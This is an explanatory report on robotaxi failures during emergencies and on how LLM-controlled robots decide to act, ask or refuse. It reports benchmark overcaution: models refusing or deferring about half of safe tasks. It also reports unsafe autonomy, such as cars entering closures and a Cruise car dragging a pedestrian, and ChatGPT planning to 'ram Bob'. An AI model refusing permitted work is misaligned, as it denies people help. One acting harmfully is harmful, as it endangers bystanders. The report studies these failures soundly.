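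According to Waymo's filing, 829 of its robotaxis drove in the area affected by the power outage between noon and 11 pm and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, almost two per car. In over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in the rest, at least 63 by the count of SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. SFCTA also says that over 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled, but that figure must count stalls rather than cars, because Waymo had only about 1,000 robotaxis in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*.

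Even the count of 1,593 stops probably overstates the effect of the dark signals. It includes cars caught in ordinary congestion, and Waymo says it would have to review each stop to be certain whether the car needed help. But the company declined to tell city supervisors how long its cars had blocked traffic, so a stop in the count could have lasted two minutes or an hour.

A few of the stalls did serious harm. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the city's transport agency wrote with its fire, police and emergency departments, describes three:

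- At about 2:20 pm, a Waymo blocked traffic at the burning substation, and firefighters had to move it so that more crews could get in.
- An ambulance sent out at 5:14 pm met a disabled Waymo on the way and arrived 40 minutes late.
- Shortly after 5:32 pm, a Waymo blocked a fire crew on its way to another fire. A dispatcher called the company at 5:43 and was still on hold ten minutes later.

The substation case happened more than two hours before the backlog that Waymo describes, so slow answers do not explain everything, but they help explain why the cars were hard to move. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, totaling over two and a half hours, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Waymo told the supervisors that the surge in requests from its cars had also delayed answers on the hotline.

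The transport agency counted 42 separate incidents with driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Seven of the 42 blocked public transport, delaying one vehicle by 41 minutes. Most reports came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service. A suspension stops new trips, but cars already on the road still have to get off it.

### Fewer questions, more staff or fewer cars

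Waymo's main remedy was to make its cars request confirmation less often. Wang (2026) reports in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* that the company can now mark an area as blacked out, so cars there need not contact an assistant at dark traffic lights. Waymo had introduced these confirmation requests as a precaution when it was starting out. It also added an alert for sudden increases in them.

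Critics blamed Waymo's staffing. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called the stoppage an "operational management failure", according to Fortune. He thinks Waymo could not help so many cars at once and should have suspended service as soon as they had trouble. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup staff for catastrophic failures. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* reports that both also want extra permit conditions for large fleets.

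A simple model helps to compare these remedies. Suppose *n* cars are on the road, the assistants can answer *m* questions a minute, and each car drives for *d* minutes between getting one answer and asking its next question. If the assistants can't keep up, the queue grows until each car waits

*w* = *n*/*m* − *d*

minutes for an answer. The reason is that the assistants need *n*/*m* minutes to answer every car once, and each car spends *d* of those minutes driving. With made-up numbers:

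| Situation | Cars | Answers per minute | Minutes driven between questions | Wait for an answer | Cars standing still |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary evening | 800 | 100 | 10 | Seconds | Few |
| Blackout | 800 | 100 | 5 | 3 minutes | 300 |
| Blackout, half as many questions | 800 | 100 | 10 | Seconds | Few |
| Blackout, twice as many assistants | 800 | 200 | 5 | Seconds | Few |
| Blackout, half as many cars | 400 | 100 | 5 | Seconds | Few |

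There is almost no wait until the assistants reach their limit, and then hundreds of cars stop. A company whose assistants coped with every small outage could therefore be badly surprised by a large one.

All three remedies work equally well in the model, but they differ in practice. Asking less often is the cheapest and suits dark traffic lights, provided that the cars can cross safely without help. The 7,000 crossings are encouraging, but Waymo does not say in how many of them the car asked for help. Asking less often would help much less in an earthquake, when the cars would have new questions about cracked roads and fallen wires. More staff would help with any question, but most of them would have nothing to do on an ordinary day. Taking cars off the road also works for any question, if the company does it before the cars get stuck.

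Real delays can also be worse than the formula predicts. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that poor methods for sorting and assigning requests can make delays spiral. Some robotaxis were also blocking others, so an assistant might have to free the car in front before helping the car behind.

A fallback for when an answer doesn't arrive in time would limit the damage however long the queue became. After 30 seconds without an answer, a car could treat the junction as a four-way stop, or pull in at the kerb if it was too unsure to cross. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, says its vehicles make a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway if no assistant responds. Waymo's cars look for a place to pull over if they cannot keep a stable connection, but during the blackout the connection may have been fine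 and the answer late. Smith argues that a car which pauses in a live lane has not reached a minimal risk condition, and that a system designed to pause there arguably should not count as fully able to manage without a driver.

A whole fleet can stop even without a queue. Engadget reports that a system malfunction in Wuhan, China, left at least 100 robotaxis standing in the middle of the road. Cars that depend on the same system can all fail at once, which is very unlikely with a hundred human drivers. If the fault is in the driving software, permission to proceed is useless, and the cars need a separate backup that can at least get them to the kerb. Otherwise somebody has to tow them, which would be a lot of work, judging by the 63 retrievals in San Francisco.

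### Who answers the cars

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote assistants. In its reply, which Markey published, Waymo said that about 70 assistants are on duty at any time for a fleet of over 3,000 cars. That is at least 43 cars each, although the load is lighter when many cars are parked. About half the assistants work in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines. They respond to requests from any car as they come in, rather than watching particular cars.

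The companies differ in what they let assistants do. The delays below are the time a signal takes to travel one way between car and assistant. They come from the letters and from the report that followed, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

| Company | What its assistants may do | Signal delay |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Advise only | Not given |
| May Mobility | Suggest or approve driving choices | 100–140 milliseconds, at worst 500 |
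| Tesla | Advise and, as a last resort, drive at up to 16 km/h | Not given |
| Waymo | Advise; a special team can also move a stopped car off a fast road at 3 km/h | 150 milliseconds from the US, 250 from abroad |
| Zoox | Advise only | At worst 333 milliseconds |

These assistants mostly answer questions such as whether a road is closed, so a delay of a quarter of a second matters little. Markey's office treats the longer delays as a serious risk, which they would be for someone steering a car at speed. For the assistants' work, the time a question spends in a queue matters far more. Waymo says an answer normally takes seconds, including the assistant's thinking time, but some cars waited for minutes during the blackout.

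Zoox, which Amazon owns, says in its letter that it monitors how busy its assistants are and, if necessary, will take robotaxis out of service, bring in more assistants or pass work to another centre. This is a useful precaution that combines two of the critics' remedies and doesn't depend on knowing why assistants are getting more questions. The letter gives no record of how well it works in a disaster.

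All seven companies refused to say how often their assistants help. Waymo also calls its cars-per-assistant ratio a trade secret, although it can be roughly estimated from the company's letter, as above. Without knowing how often cars ask questions, outsiders cannot tell how close a fleet is to the point where the queue starts to grow rapidly. Waymo says its cars resolve the vast majority of questions themselves before anyone answers. Much of the assistants' work therefore adds little, and they may still be doing that work when a city loses power.

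### A wrong answer about a school bus

A prompt answer can also be wrong. On 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. Texas law requires drivers to stop for such a bus. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes what happened next:

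1. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.
2. Three other cars drove past the bus.
3. The Waymo asked a remote assistant whether this was a school bus with active signals.
4. Another car passed, and the assistant, who was in Michigan, answered "No".
5. The Waymo drove past the bus, and the car behind it followed.

Nobody was hurt, but asking led the Waymo from a correct decision to a dangerous one. It was right to stop, and staying there would probably have delayed it by a minute or so.

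Wrongly passing the bus would have been much worse than wrongly waiting behind it. Suppose that passing a bus while children are boarding does 1,000 times as much harm, on average, as waiting a minute for nothing. Acting on a "no" is then worthwhile only if fewer than about one in 1,000 such answers is wrong. People who answer one quick question after another are unlikely to be that accurate. For questions like this, the car could require a second assistant to agree, or stay put for as long as it detects flashing lights. It might then sometimes wait behind a parked bus until someone came to fetch the car.

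Every company told Markey's office that its cars would ignore dangerous advice, but the office's report argues that the Austin case casts doubt on this. The doubt seems justified. A car can reject advice that contradicts what it detects, such as a suggested path through a cyclist. But it requests help with a bus because its software can't interpret the scene confidently, so it has little basis for overruling the answer. The report also criticises Waymo for using assistants abroad who don't have US driving licences, but the assistant in the Austin case was in Michigan.

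Human error does not explain the whole problem. Texas officials had reported at least 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year before Waymo recalled its cars in December, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). The recall updated the software of 3,067 cars, but Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports another violation on 25 March.

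### Moving after a crash

The worst known case of a robotaxi acting on its own happened in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software had not recognised that she was underneath, so the car then pulled over to get out of traffic and dragged her about six metres. Cruise later recalled its cars to correct software that could make them pull over after a crash when they should have stayed still. Regulators revoked Cruise's permit, and the company eventually ceased operations, according to Insurance Journal.

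Pulling over after a crash is usually sensible because a car left in a traffic lane may cause another crash. In effect, Cruise's allow list included pulling over without the condition that nobody was under the car. Sensors that watch the road may be poor at detecting a person there. Someone looking at the cameras might do better, and waiting for them would have blocked the lane for a few minutes. After a collision with a pedestrian, a car should therefore ask before it moves, unless staying put exposes someone to a greater danger, such as a fire.

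When a Waymo hit a student in Santa Monica in early 2026, the car stopped in its lane almost at once. A remote assistant called the emergency number and later gave the car directions to the kerb, according to the NTSB. The student had already walked to the pavement with minor injuries, so the case doesn't show what the car would have done with somebody trapped underneath. Waymo's letter to Markey says that its cars are designed to pull over after a collision whether or not a person has confirmed it. Pulling over is safe only if the car can tell when it must not move, such as when someone is under it.

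### Floods, smoke and closed lanes

In April 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio drove into a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 miles (64 kilometres) an hour. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* reports that the software might slow a car for standing water but not stop it. Slowing down is a sensible compromise for a puddle, but a car may still lose control in deep water. Waymo recalled 3,791 cars, all of which had the problem.

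Waymo responded the same day by tightening weather restrictions and changing the maps its cars use. These measures work like a temporary deny list, keeping cars away from places where they might have to judge the depth of water. The Los Angeles Times reported in May that a full remedy was still in development. The restrictions are a good stopgap, but they depend on the company knowing where floods will occur.

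Zoox had a similar failure. In July 2026, the company recalled over a hundred vehicles that could fail to identify smoke, after one drove into an active emergency, according to Engadget. Permission to act and rules about asking don't help if the car doesn't detect the danger.

Other cars drove into roadworks. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes six cases in Phoenix and seven around San Francisco in April and May. The recall notice gives two possible causes. A car might fail to recognise the construction zone, or it might give too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. A designer risks the second error by letting a machine weigh one harm against another. When the open lanes are full of merging traffic, a closed lane may look safest even though people may be working in it.

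Waymo stopped using freeways while it investigated, and then recalled nearly 3,900 cars. In November, three of its cars entered another closure near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways until the company shows it has corrected the problem. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that by the end of the month Waymo had recalled all 4,488 of its cars, both for entering closed freeway lanes and for failing to stay stopped when police signalled by hand.

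The freeway ban is crude because it also rules out thousands of trips that would have gone safely. But the DMV imposed it only after narrower corrections had failed, and it works even if a car fails to recognise a traffic cone.

### Keeping robotaxis out of an area

A California law, AB 1777, lets emergency officials temporarily add a place to every robotaxi's deny list. Since 1 July 2026, an official at a fire, for example, has been able to send companies an electronic message marking out an area. Each company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area, according to Plural Policy's summary of the law. The official decides how long the order lasts and can extend it.

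California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) adds that cars inside the area must leave and others must stay out. If a company's cars do not comply, the DMV can restrict or suspend its permit. Companies must also respond to calls from first responders within 30 seconds, which would have made the dispatchers' waits in December much shorter.

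The two-minute limit applies to the company's order, not to the cars' departure. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the manufacturer has to issue a direction to its fleet. This is realistic, because a car stuck in traffic can't leave in two minutes. But a company could meet its deadline while a stalled car still blocked firefighters. Cars leaving the area may also obstruct incoming fire engines, and people trying to get out could not call a robotaxi.

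Before the law took effect, robotaxis did not reliably stay out of areas they had been told to avoid. During the December blackout, the city messaged companies at 5:32 and 5:37 pm to avoid the area of the fire near Grant Avenue. At 5:53, dispatchers were still trying to get a Waymo removed from the avenue. A deputy fire chief told the supervisors that another time, a Waymo inside an area cars had been told to avoid came so close to a fire scene that a firefighter had to leave other work to deal with it.

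There has been little evidence since then. On 4 July, three days after the power to issue these orders took effect, more than 100,000 people gathered on San Francisco's waterfront for fireworks. The city had planned a geofence to manage the traffic, but several robotaxis still stalled in traffic lanes, and tow trucks took three to four hours to remove some of them, according to CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations*. Waymo said that some batteries had died in the heavy traffic. The event shows that keeping cars out of one area may help little if they get stuck in the streets around it. It does not show how fast a fleet obeys an emergency order, because this geofence was arranged in advance for a public event.

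For Fleet Week in October, San Francisco kept robotaxis out of a large part of the northern waterfront from 10 am to 6 pm for three days, while ordinary taxis could still enter. CBS News' *San Francisco cracks down on where robotaxis can go during Fleet Week* lists the boundaries street by street. Planned bans like this one are easier to obey than an emergency order because cars can be out of the area before the ban begins.

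Texas will also require robotaxi companies to have a licence and an emergency response plan, and will oversee their fleets more closely, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). In March, a stuck Waymo blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, and the ambulance driver had to reverse and take another route, according to Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos*. A response plan could specify who may move such a car and how quickly the company must help, but it will not clear the lane unless someone has practised carrying it out.

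San Francisco wants companies to do that practice with the city, first in tabletop exercises and then on the road where necessary. The city also argues that the requirements should grow with fleet size. Jalopnik's *Waymo's Confusion Around Emergency Vehicles Is Only Getting Worse* reports that the city's emergency director, Mary Ellen Carroll, told federal regulators that some of Waymo's earlier improvements were "backsliding". A fleet that has passed an exercise may therefore need to repeat it after a software update.

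In July 2026, a member of Congress from California proposed a bill to extend emergency geofences and a 24-hour hotline to the whole country. KQED's *‘Waymo’ Coordination Needed* reports that the bill would also have the federal road safety regulator write national emergency standards for driverless cars. The bill as proposed included no money for the training that fire and police departments would need.

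## How robots run by language models decide to act, ask or refuse

A robotaxi has one job, so its maker can foresee most of what it might do. This is much harder with a home robot that plans its actions with a large language model (LLM), an AI program trained on huge amounts of text. Its owner can ask for anything she can put into words, and the model may produce a plan that the people who wrote the lists never thought of.

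In an emergency, a language model might suggest a very helpful action that few owners would put on an allow list, such as laying a wet towel along the bottom of the bedroom door when the hall is filling with smoke. It may also propose harmful actions. Khalastchi (2026), in *When "No Worries" Went Wrong*, recalls a demonstration, without a robot, in which somebody asked ChatGPT for a robot behaviour to "ram Bob". ChatGPT produced a plausible sequence of steps for approaching Bob and driving at him.

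Language models also let people write rules in everyday language, such as "don't let the house burn down", whereas an older gate needs exact conditions on actions, objects and rooms. However, the model may not interpret the rule as the owner meant it.

### The Pre-Execution Safety Gate

*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate called SafeGate that checks each command before the robot plans how to carry it out. The gate then authorises the command, rejects it, or defers it to a person.

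Suppose the owner phones and tells the robot to carry the smoking pan out to the garden. SafeGate first has a language model look for hazards at three levels, with more information at each:

- *The command alone:* hot oil can burn people.
- *The surroundings as well:* the robot needs a free hand to open the garden door.
- *The people as well:* a four-year-old may be in the hall.

At each of the three levels, the model considers four kinds of hazard, making 12 checks in all. Physical hazards include burns, and psychological ones include frightening somebody. Operational hazards arise when a task is beyond the robot's abilities. Consequential hazards, such as a hot pan left on the garden path, remain after the task is over. The model also estimates how severe each hazard is and whether anything can prevent it, and lists any missing information instead of assuming the best.

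SafeGate then matches each hazard to a template from a library that the researchers wrote by hand, drawing on the safety standard ISO 13482. A template for carrying hot liquids might require the robot to keep a certain distance from people. The software fills in the details, here the pan and the child.

The decision itself does not involve a language model. An ordinary program goes through six rules in order and follows the first one that applies:

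| Order | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | There is a severe hazard that nothing can prevent | Reject |
| 2 | There is a severe hazard, and it is unclear whether anything can prevent it | Ask |
| 3 | There is a hazard with no template | Hold the command until somebody adds a template |
| 4 | Information critical to safety is missing | Ask |
| 5 | There may be a hazard of the highest severity, but the model is unsure | Ask |
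| 6 | None of the above | Authorise |

With the pan, SafeGate would probably get to the fourth rule and ask whether the child is in the hall. Once it has the answer, it can run the check again. But if the model also finds that the pan could set fire to the curtains, and the library has no template for curtains, the third rule applies first. An answer about the child then no longer helps, because somebody would have to write the missing template while the oil heats up.

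None of the six rules takes into account what happens if the robot does nothing. SafeGate rejects a command to throw a fire blanket over a burning pan if doing so carries a severe risk that nothing can prevent, even if the kitchen will otherwise burn down.

The sixth rule is also a weak point, because if the model overlooks a hazard, none of the first five rules applies and the command goes through, just as a harmful action that nobody put on a deny list would. If the model finds a hazard that has no template, SafeGate holds the command, much like a robot that refuses by default.

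### Contracts during execution

For each command it authorises, SafeGate assembles a *task safety contract* from the templates, with three kinds of condition. *Invariants* must hold at every step, such as "the pan is at least a metre from any person". *Guards* must hold before a particular action, such as "the garden door is open" before the robot picks up the pan. *Abort conditions* must never come true, such as "there is oil on the floor".

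Before the robot moves, the software goes through the plan. It tracks where the robot, the objects and the people would be after each step, which objects are hot or sharp, and which doors are open, and it tests every condition along the way. If the plan fails a test, the planner gets a limited number of attempts to repair it before SafeGate rejects the command. While the robot carries out the plan, a monitor checks the conditions again before and after each action.

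These later checks catch bad plans and surprises during execution, but they do not make up for a poor hazard report, because the contract contains only conditions for hazards that the model found. If the report leaves out the child, the contract will not require the robot to keep away from her.

The monitor also responds to every violation by halting the robot and rejecting all later actions. This prevents a planner from overriding the halt, and it is fine for tasks like laundry. But a robot halted in the hall while carrying a pan of burning oil could not put the pan down.

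### How SafeGate performed

Obi and colleagues tested the hazard checks and the six rules on 230 written commands. They compared SafeGate with two language models that made the decision directly, and with two earlier systems, SELP and RoboGuard, which check commands against constraints but cannot ask for help.

| System | Safe commands authorised | Unsafe commands authorised | Ambiguous commands deferred |
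|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 92.8% | 0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o alone | 51.8% | 0% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 12.0% | 0% | 71.7% |
| SELP | 85.5% | 26.0% | Cannot defer |
| RoboGuard | 74.7% | 39.0% | Cannot defer |

SafeGate's main achievement was blocking every unsafe command without blocking many safe ones. GPT-4o alone deferred nearly half of the safe commands, which include requests as routine as fetching a towel from a shelf. SafeGate also used GPT-4o for its hazard checks, so the improvement came from the structure around the model.

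None of the 100 unsafe commands was authorised, but the true authorisation rate for commands of this kind could still be as high as 3% at the 95% confidence level. The models are also old now, so the comparison is better evidence about the design than about what a current robot would do.

SafeGate did worst at asking for more information, which was the right response to an ambiguous command. It asked less than a third of the time, while GPT-4o alone almost always did. Obi and colleagues partly defend this because SafeGate can settle some ambiguous cases by reasoning, but they accept that its deferral needs more work. The difference matters a great deal to an owner, because a command like "Bring the bottle from the fridge to the person in the bedroom" is harmless if the bottle contains water and the person is an adult, but may not be otherwise.

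In a further test with 30 simulated household scenes, SafeGate blocked all 30 hazardous commands, while RoboGuard let 28 through. SELP takes its constraints from the wording of the command, so it let through all ten commands in which the danger came from missing information. But every command was hazardous, so a system that rejected everything would have matched SafeGate's score.

### Knowing when to ask

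A language model can be confident and wrong, so a robot should not simply ask for help whenever the model's confidence is low. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, an influential way round this problem based on a statistical method called *conformal prediction*. KnowNo uses the model's past confidence in correct answers to work out how much confidence is enough.

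In KnowNo, the language model writes four possible next steps for a request, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a confidence between 0 and 1, and KnowNo keeps every option whose confidence is above a threshold. If only one remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, the robot asks a person to choose.

The threshold comes from *N* practice requests for which people have marked the correct option. For each of them, let *κ* be 1 minus the model's confidence in the correct option, so a high *κ* means that the model did badly. Let *ε* be the failure rate that the owner will accept. Sort the values of *κ* from lowest to highest and take the one in position

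⌈(*N* + 1)(1 − *ε*)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. If this value is *q*, the threshold is 1 − *q*.

Suppose there are 19 practice requests and the owner accepts one failure in ten. The position is 20 × 0.9 = 18. If the second-lowest confidence in a correct option was 0.20, then *q* is 0.80 and the threshold is 0.20. Now the owner says "sort out the pan", once when a dirty pan is standing on the worktop and once when a pan of oil is smoking on the hob. With made-up confidences:

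| Option | Dirty pan | Smoking oil |
|---|---|---|
| Wash it in the sink | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| Put it in the dishwasher | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| Put it in the cupboard | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Switch off the hob | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Something not listed | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| What the robot does | Asks: sink or dishwasher? | Takes the oil to the sink |

The first result is sensible, since the dishwasher would ruin a cast-iron pan. The second could cause a fireball, and the robot does not ask because only one option is above the threshold. A current model would probably not choose to put burning-hot oil under a tap, but if it did, KnowNo would not stop the robot.

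### What the guarantee covers

KnowNo guarantees that the robot chooses correctly at least 90% of the time, provided that new requests come from the same source as the 19 practice requests and the person always picks the correct option when it is offered. A new request's *κ* is then equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of landing in one of the first 18, and in those cases the correct option is above the threshold. The guarantee holds even if the model's confidences are poor, because the threshold then drops and the robot asks more often. Ren and colleagues used 400 practice requests, so they could give a similar guarantee for one particular set of practice requests, with 99% certainty. They also extended the method to tasks with several steps.

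The crucial assumption is that new situations resemble the practice ones. An owner who makes 20 requests a day and has one fire in ten years makes about 73,000 requests in that time. A random sample of 400 would have about a 0.5% chance of including one made during the fire, so the threshold would almost certainly be based only on routine requests, such as laundry and dishes.

Even if the sample were large enough, the guarantee would be an average over all requests. A robot could make the wrong choice in every fire and still be right 90% of the time. A ruined kitchen and a badly folded shirt would each count as one failure. The guarantee also depends on somebody answering when the robot asks, and an answer becomes less useful the longer the oil heats.

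The experiments support the method for ordinary tasks. A real robot arm sorting toy food succeeded in 74% of 50 trials, against a target of 75%, compared with 38% when it never asked for help. But it needed help in 92% of the trials. A mobile robot in an office kitchen chose the right plan in 87% of cases, slightly above its target of 85%, but completed only 76% of its tasks, because the guarantee covers only the choice of action, not whether the robot carries it out. The researchers made these tasks ambiguous on purpose, so a robot at home should need to ask less often. *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (2024) takes the same approach to teams of robots.

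### Asking when the situation is unfamiliar

A different approach is for the robot to ask for help when a situation is too unlike any it has asked about before. The computer scientist Benjamin Plaut and colleagues proved in 2024 what this can achieve when some mistakes are irreparable. In their model, a learner makes a long series of decisions, each with some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and can consult a mentor. The learner tries to maximise the product of these chances, which is its chance of avoiding catastrophe in every decision. Small risks add up quickly, so a robot that is 99.9% safe at each of 1,000 decisions has only a 37% chance of getting through them all.

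They first show that, in general, any learner must either keep asking about a fixed share of its decisions forever or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

The second result is more hopeful, but it assumes that the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn by standard methods, and that what the mentor would do in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Under these assumptions, there is a method that asks for help at a rate that shrinks towards zero over time, while its safety approaches the mentor's. In 2025, Plaut and colleagues extended this result to settings where each action changes later situations, sometimes irreversibly.

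For the smoking pan, this seems a better principle than KnowNo's. A robot that had only ever asked about laundry would recognise the burning kitchen as unfamiliar and ask, however confident its language model was. But the theorems assume that the mentor answers at once, and the robot's owner may be on a plane. They also describe long-run behaviour, which a household robot never reaches with fires because it meets too few of them. If it meets one in ten years, it will still be asking what to do about fires at the end of its working life.

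### Asking too much and too little

Much newer models still find these choices difficult. Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiSafety*, tested 16 models on 1,092 tasks with a single image and 540 tasks with a sequence of images, set in homes, workplaces and public places. Most of the single images appeared in several tasks, with different instructions. For each task, the model had to choose one of six responses:

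- proceed
- refuse
- ask for missing information
- proceed with stated precautions
- recover from a failure by itself
- hand over to a person

The last two were available only for the sequences. A robot should recover by itself if it has done no irreversible harm and has a workable remedy, and should otherwise hand over. It would often deal with a smoking pan itself and hand over if the pan were burning.

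A response counted as correct only if the model also explained the danger and proposed a suitable next action. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, with 56.1% correct on single images and 61.5% on sequences. The questions were clear enough that at least two of three further experts agreed with the official choice of response in more than 90% of cases.

The leading models mostly erred on the side of caution. When it was safe to proceed, Opus 5.5 refused, asked, added precautions or handed over in 49% of the single-image tasks and 42% of the sequences. It proceeded in less than 5% of cases where it should not have. That balance suits a robot carrying knives, but in a home, where most tasks are harmless, it could soon cause approval fatigue.

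The same trade-off appears when something has already gone wrong. Opus 5.5 handed a person 22% of the failures it could have fixed itself. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B made the opposite mistake and tried to fix 85% of the cases that needed a person. Cui and colleagues then trained a smaller Qwen model on 40,000 examples. Its overall score on the sequences doubled to 27.4%, and it stopped trying to fix things that needed a person. But it handed over 56% of the failures it could have fixed, up from 7%. Training a robot to be safer can make it more dependent on people, which is a problem if nobody answers.

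In sequences that called for precautions, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra still proposed inadequate handling in 27% of the cases where it had identified the risk and chosen the right response. For example, a robot might identify hot oil as a danger to a nearby child and still plan to carry it past her.

The images and videos were computer-generated, because staging real accidents would be dangerous, and the models did not control a robot. The test also has no response option for when a person fails to answer. A model is marked correct for handing a pan fire over to a person, but the test does not cover what the robot should do for the next ten minutes.

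### Rules in plain language

People can give a robot rules in ordinary sentences because language models can read them. In 2009, roboticists told an interviewer that they did not build Asimov's laws into robots because the laws were in English and nobody could program that. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, now do something similar to building in those laws. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) describes their *robot constitution*, a set of written rules that the model receives along with each request.

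The researchers had AI models write most of the rules. Given a photograph of an ordinary room, one model suggests something that would make the room dangerous, such as a small child next to the robot, and another edits the picture to include it. A model then writes good and bad instructions for the new scene, and rules that would exclude the bad ones. The researchers also drew on hospital reports of real injuries.

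In one example, a robot chef was told to leave the kitchen with the stove on. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro flagged this as a violation of the constitution, cited a rule about identifying and addressing hazards, "particularly those involving fire or electricity", and proposed turning off the stove first.

Unlike an ordinary allow list, this rule covers a stove without mentioning one, and it requires the robot to act on a hazard rather than merely permitting it to. But the robot must still decide what counts as a hazard and how to address it. A robot that applied the rule too strictly would interrupt the owner's brother whenever he tried to sear a steak, as Asimov's robots interrupted people working in radiation.

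Sermanet and colleagues tested constitutions with a set of questions called the ASIMOV benchmark. The best score was 84.3%, which *Gemini Robotics* (2025) explains as the share of cases in which the model and human judges agree on whether something is safe or desirable. Automatic amendments, which add nuance to rules that are too simple, raised one constitution's score from 68.7% to 80.6%. Short constitutions rely more on the model already having good judgement, and long, detailed ones held up better with a model that lacked it.

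These figures show how well a model judges the instructions it is given. A robot could judge every instruction correctly and still keep folding laundry while a pan burned, if nobody had asked it about the pan.

Later versions of the benchmark come closer to real emergencies. ASIMOV-2.0, which accompanied *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), added videos and physical limits, such as how much a robot can lift. In one question, the model has to identify the last moment when somebody could have prevented an injury, which a robot needs to know when it sets a deadline fallback.

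The newest version, ASIMOV-Agentic, tests a model that directs a robot's other software. Parada (2026) writes in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that the test measures whether the model refuses unsafe requests from that software, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks for a person when uncertain. Parada gives no scores.

Google's Gemini Robotics ER 2 plans a robot's tasks and leaves the movements to another model. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that ER 2 identified the moment of a key event in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. It was much worse at judging a task's progress, choosing the right one of five levels 57.4% of the time. A robot that misjudges its progress may stop dealing with a fire too early.

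The model also stopped a humanoid when a person came near and resumed work only once the area was clear. This rule works well for tidying a room, but the robot would need an exception to lead a child out of a burning flat. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares the company's safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, which each have holes but together stop most accidents. Adding safeguards also makes a different kind of accident more likely, in which the robot never reaches the child.

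### A fixed repertoire

Khalastchi describes software that a group of companies and researchers built from 2022 for several robots, including an office robot called Alice. The software combined language models with something close to a strict allow list. People could speak to Alice freely, but the robot could carry out only behaviours that developers had written and approved.

At first, the software recognised fixed patterns, such as "where is" followed by a name. The group then added a language model that matched other wordings to these patterns, so that "Do you know Bob's whereabouts?" led to the same behaviour as "Where is Bob?" The model did not add any new behaviours, and the robot could decline a request that matched no pattern.

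The repertoire blocked actions that nobody had approved, but Khalastchi calls it brittle and laborious to extend, since developers had to write each behaviour by hand. Later, they let a model propose code for new behaviours, which a developer had to approve. This saves work, but it would not help a robot that needs to use a fire blanket on a Sunday evening, when no developer is at work, unless that behaviour had already been approved.

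The list also permitted actions that no longer made sense. One morning, a host asked Alice to tell him when the consortium's manager arrived. The manager came and the two men started talking. About 90 seconds later, Alice drove up and announced the manager, who was standing next to the host. Another time, she took coffee along a corridor that a cleaner had just mopped, because she could not detect a wet floor.

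These mistakes are funny in an office, but a robot that acts on an old answer in an emergency could do real harm. If the owner's approval to carry the pan outside arrives two minutes late, the oil may have caught fire by then, so the robot should check the pan again before it acts.

Some of the software's flexible rules would also work badly in an emergency. One optional component checked whether a request was polite and, if it wasn't, could make the robot back away, shake from side to side and ask for better manners. An owner who has just seen a fire is unlikely to phrase a request politely. Khalastchi notes that developers could replace this component with one that puts urgency first, but this would have to be done before an emergency.

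A plain-language constitution covers situations that nobody foresaw, but the owner cannot be sure how the robot will apply it. A fixed repertoire is predictable, but it gives the robot no suitable action when something new is needed. For today's home robots, it seems best to use plain language to decide which permitted action fits the situation, and a fixed check for anything that could do serious damage. The robot still cannot use an action that nobody approved, so the owner and the maker have to prepare the emergency actions with particular care.

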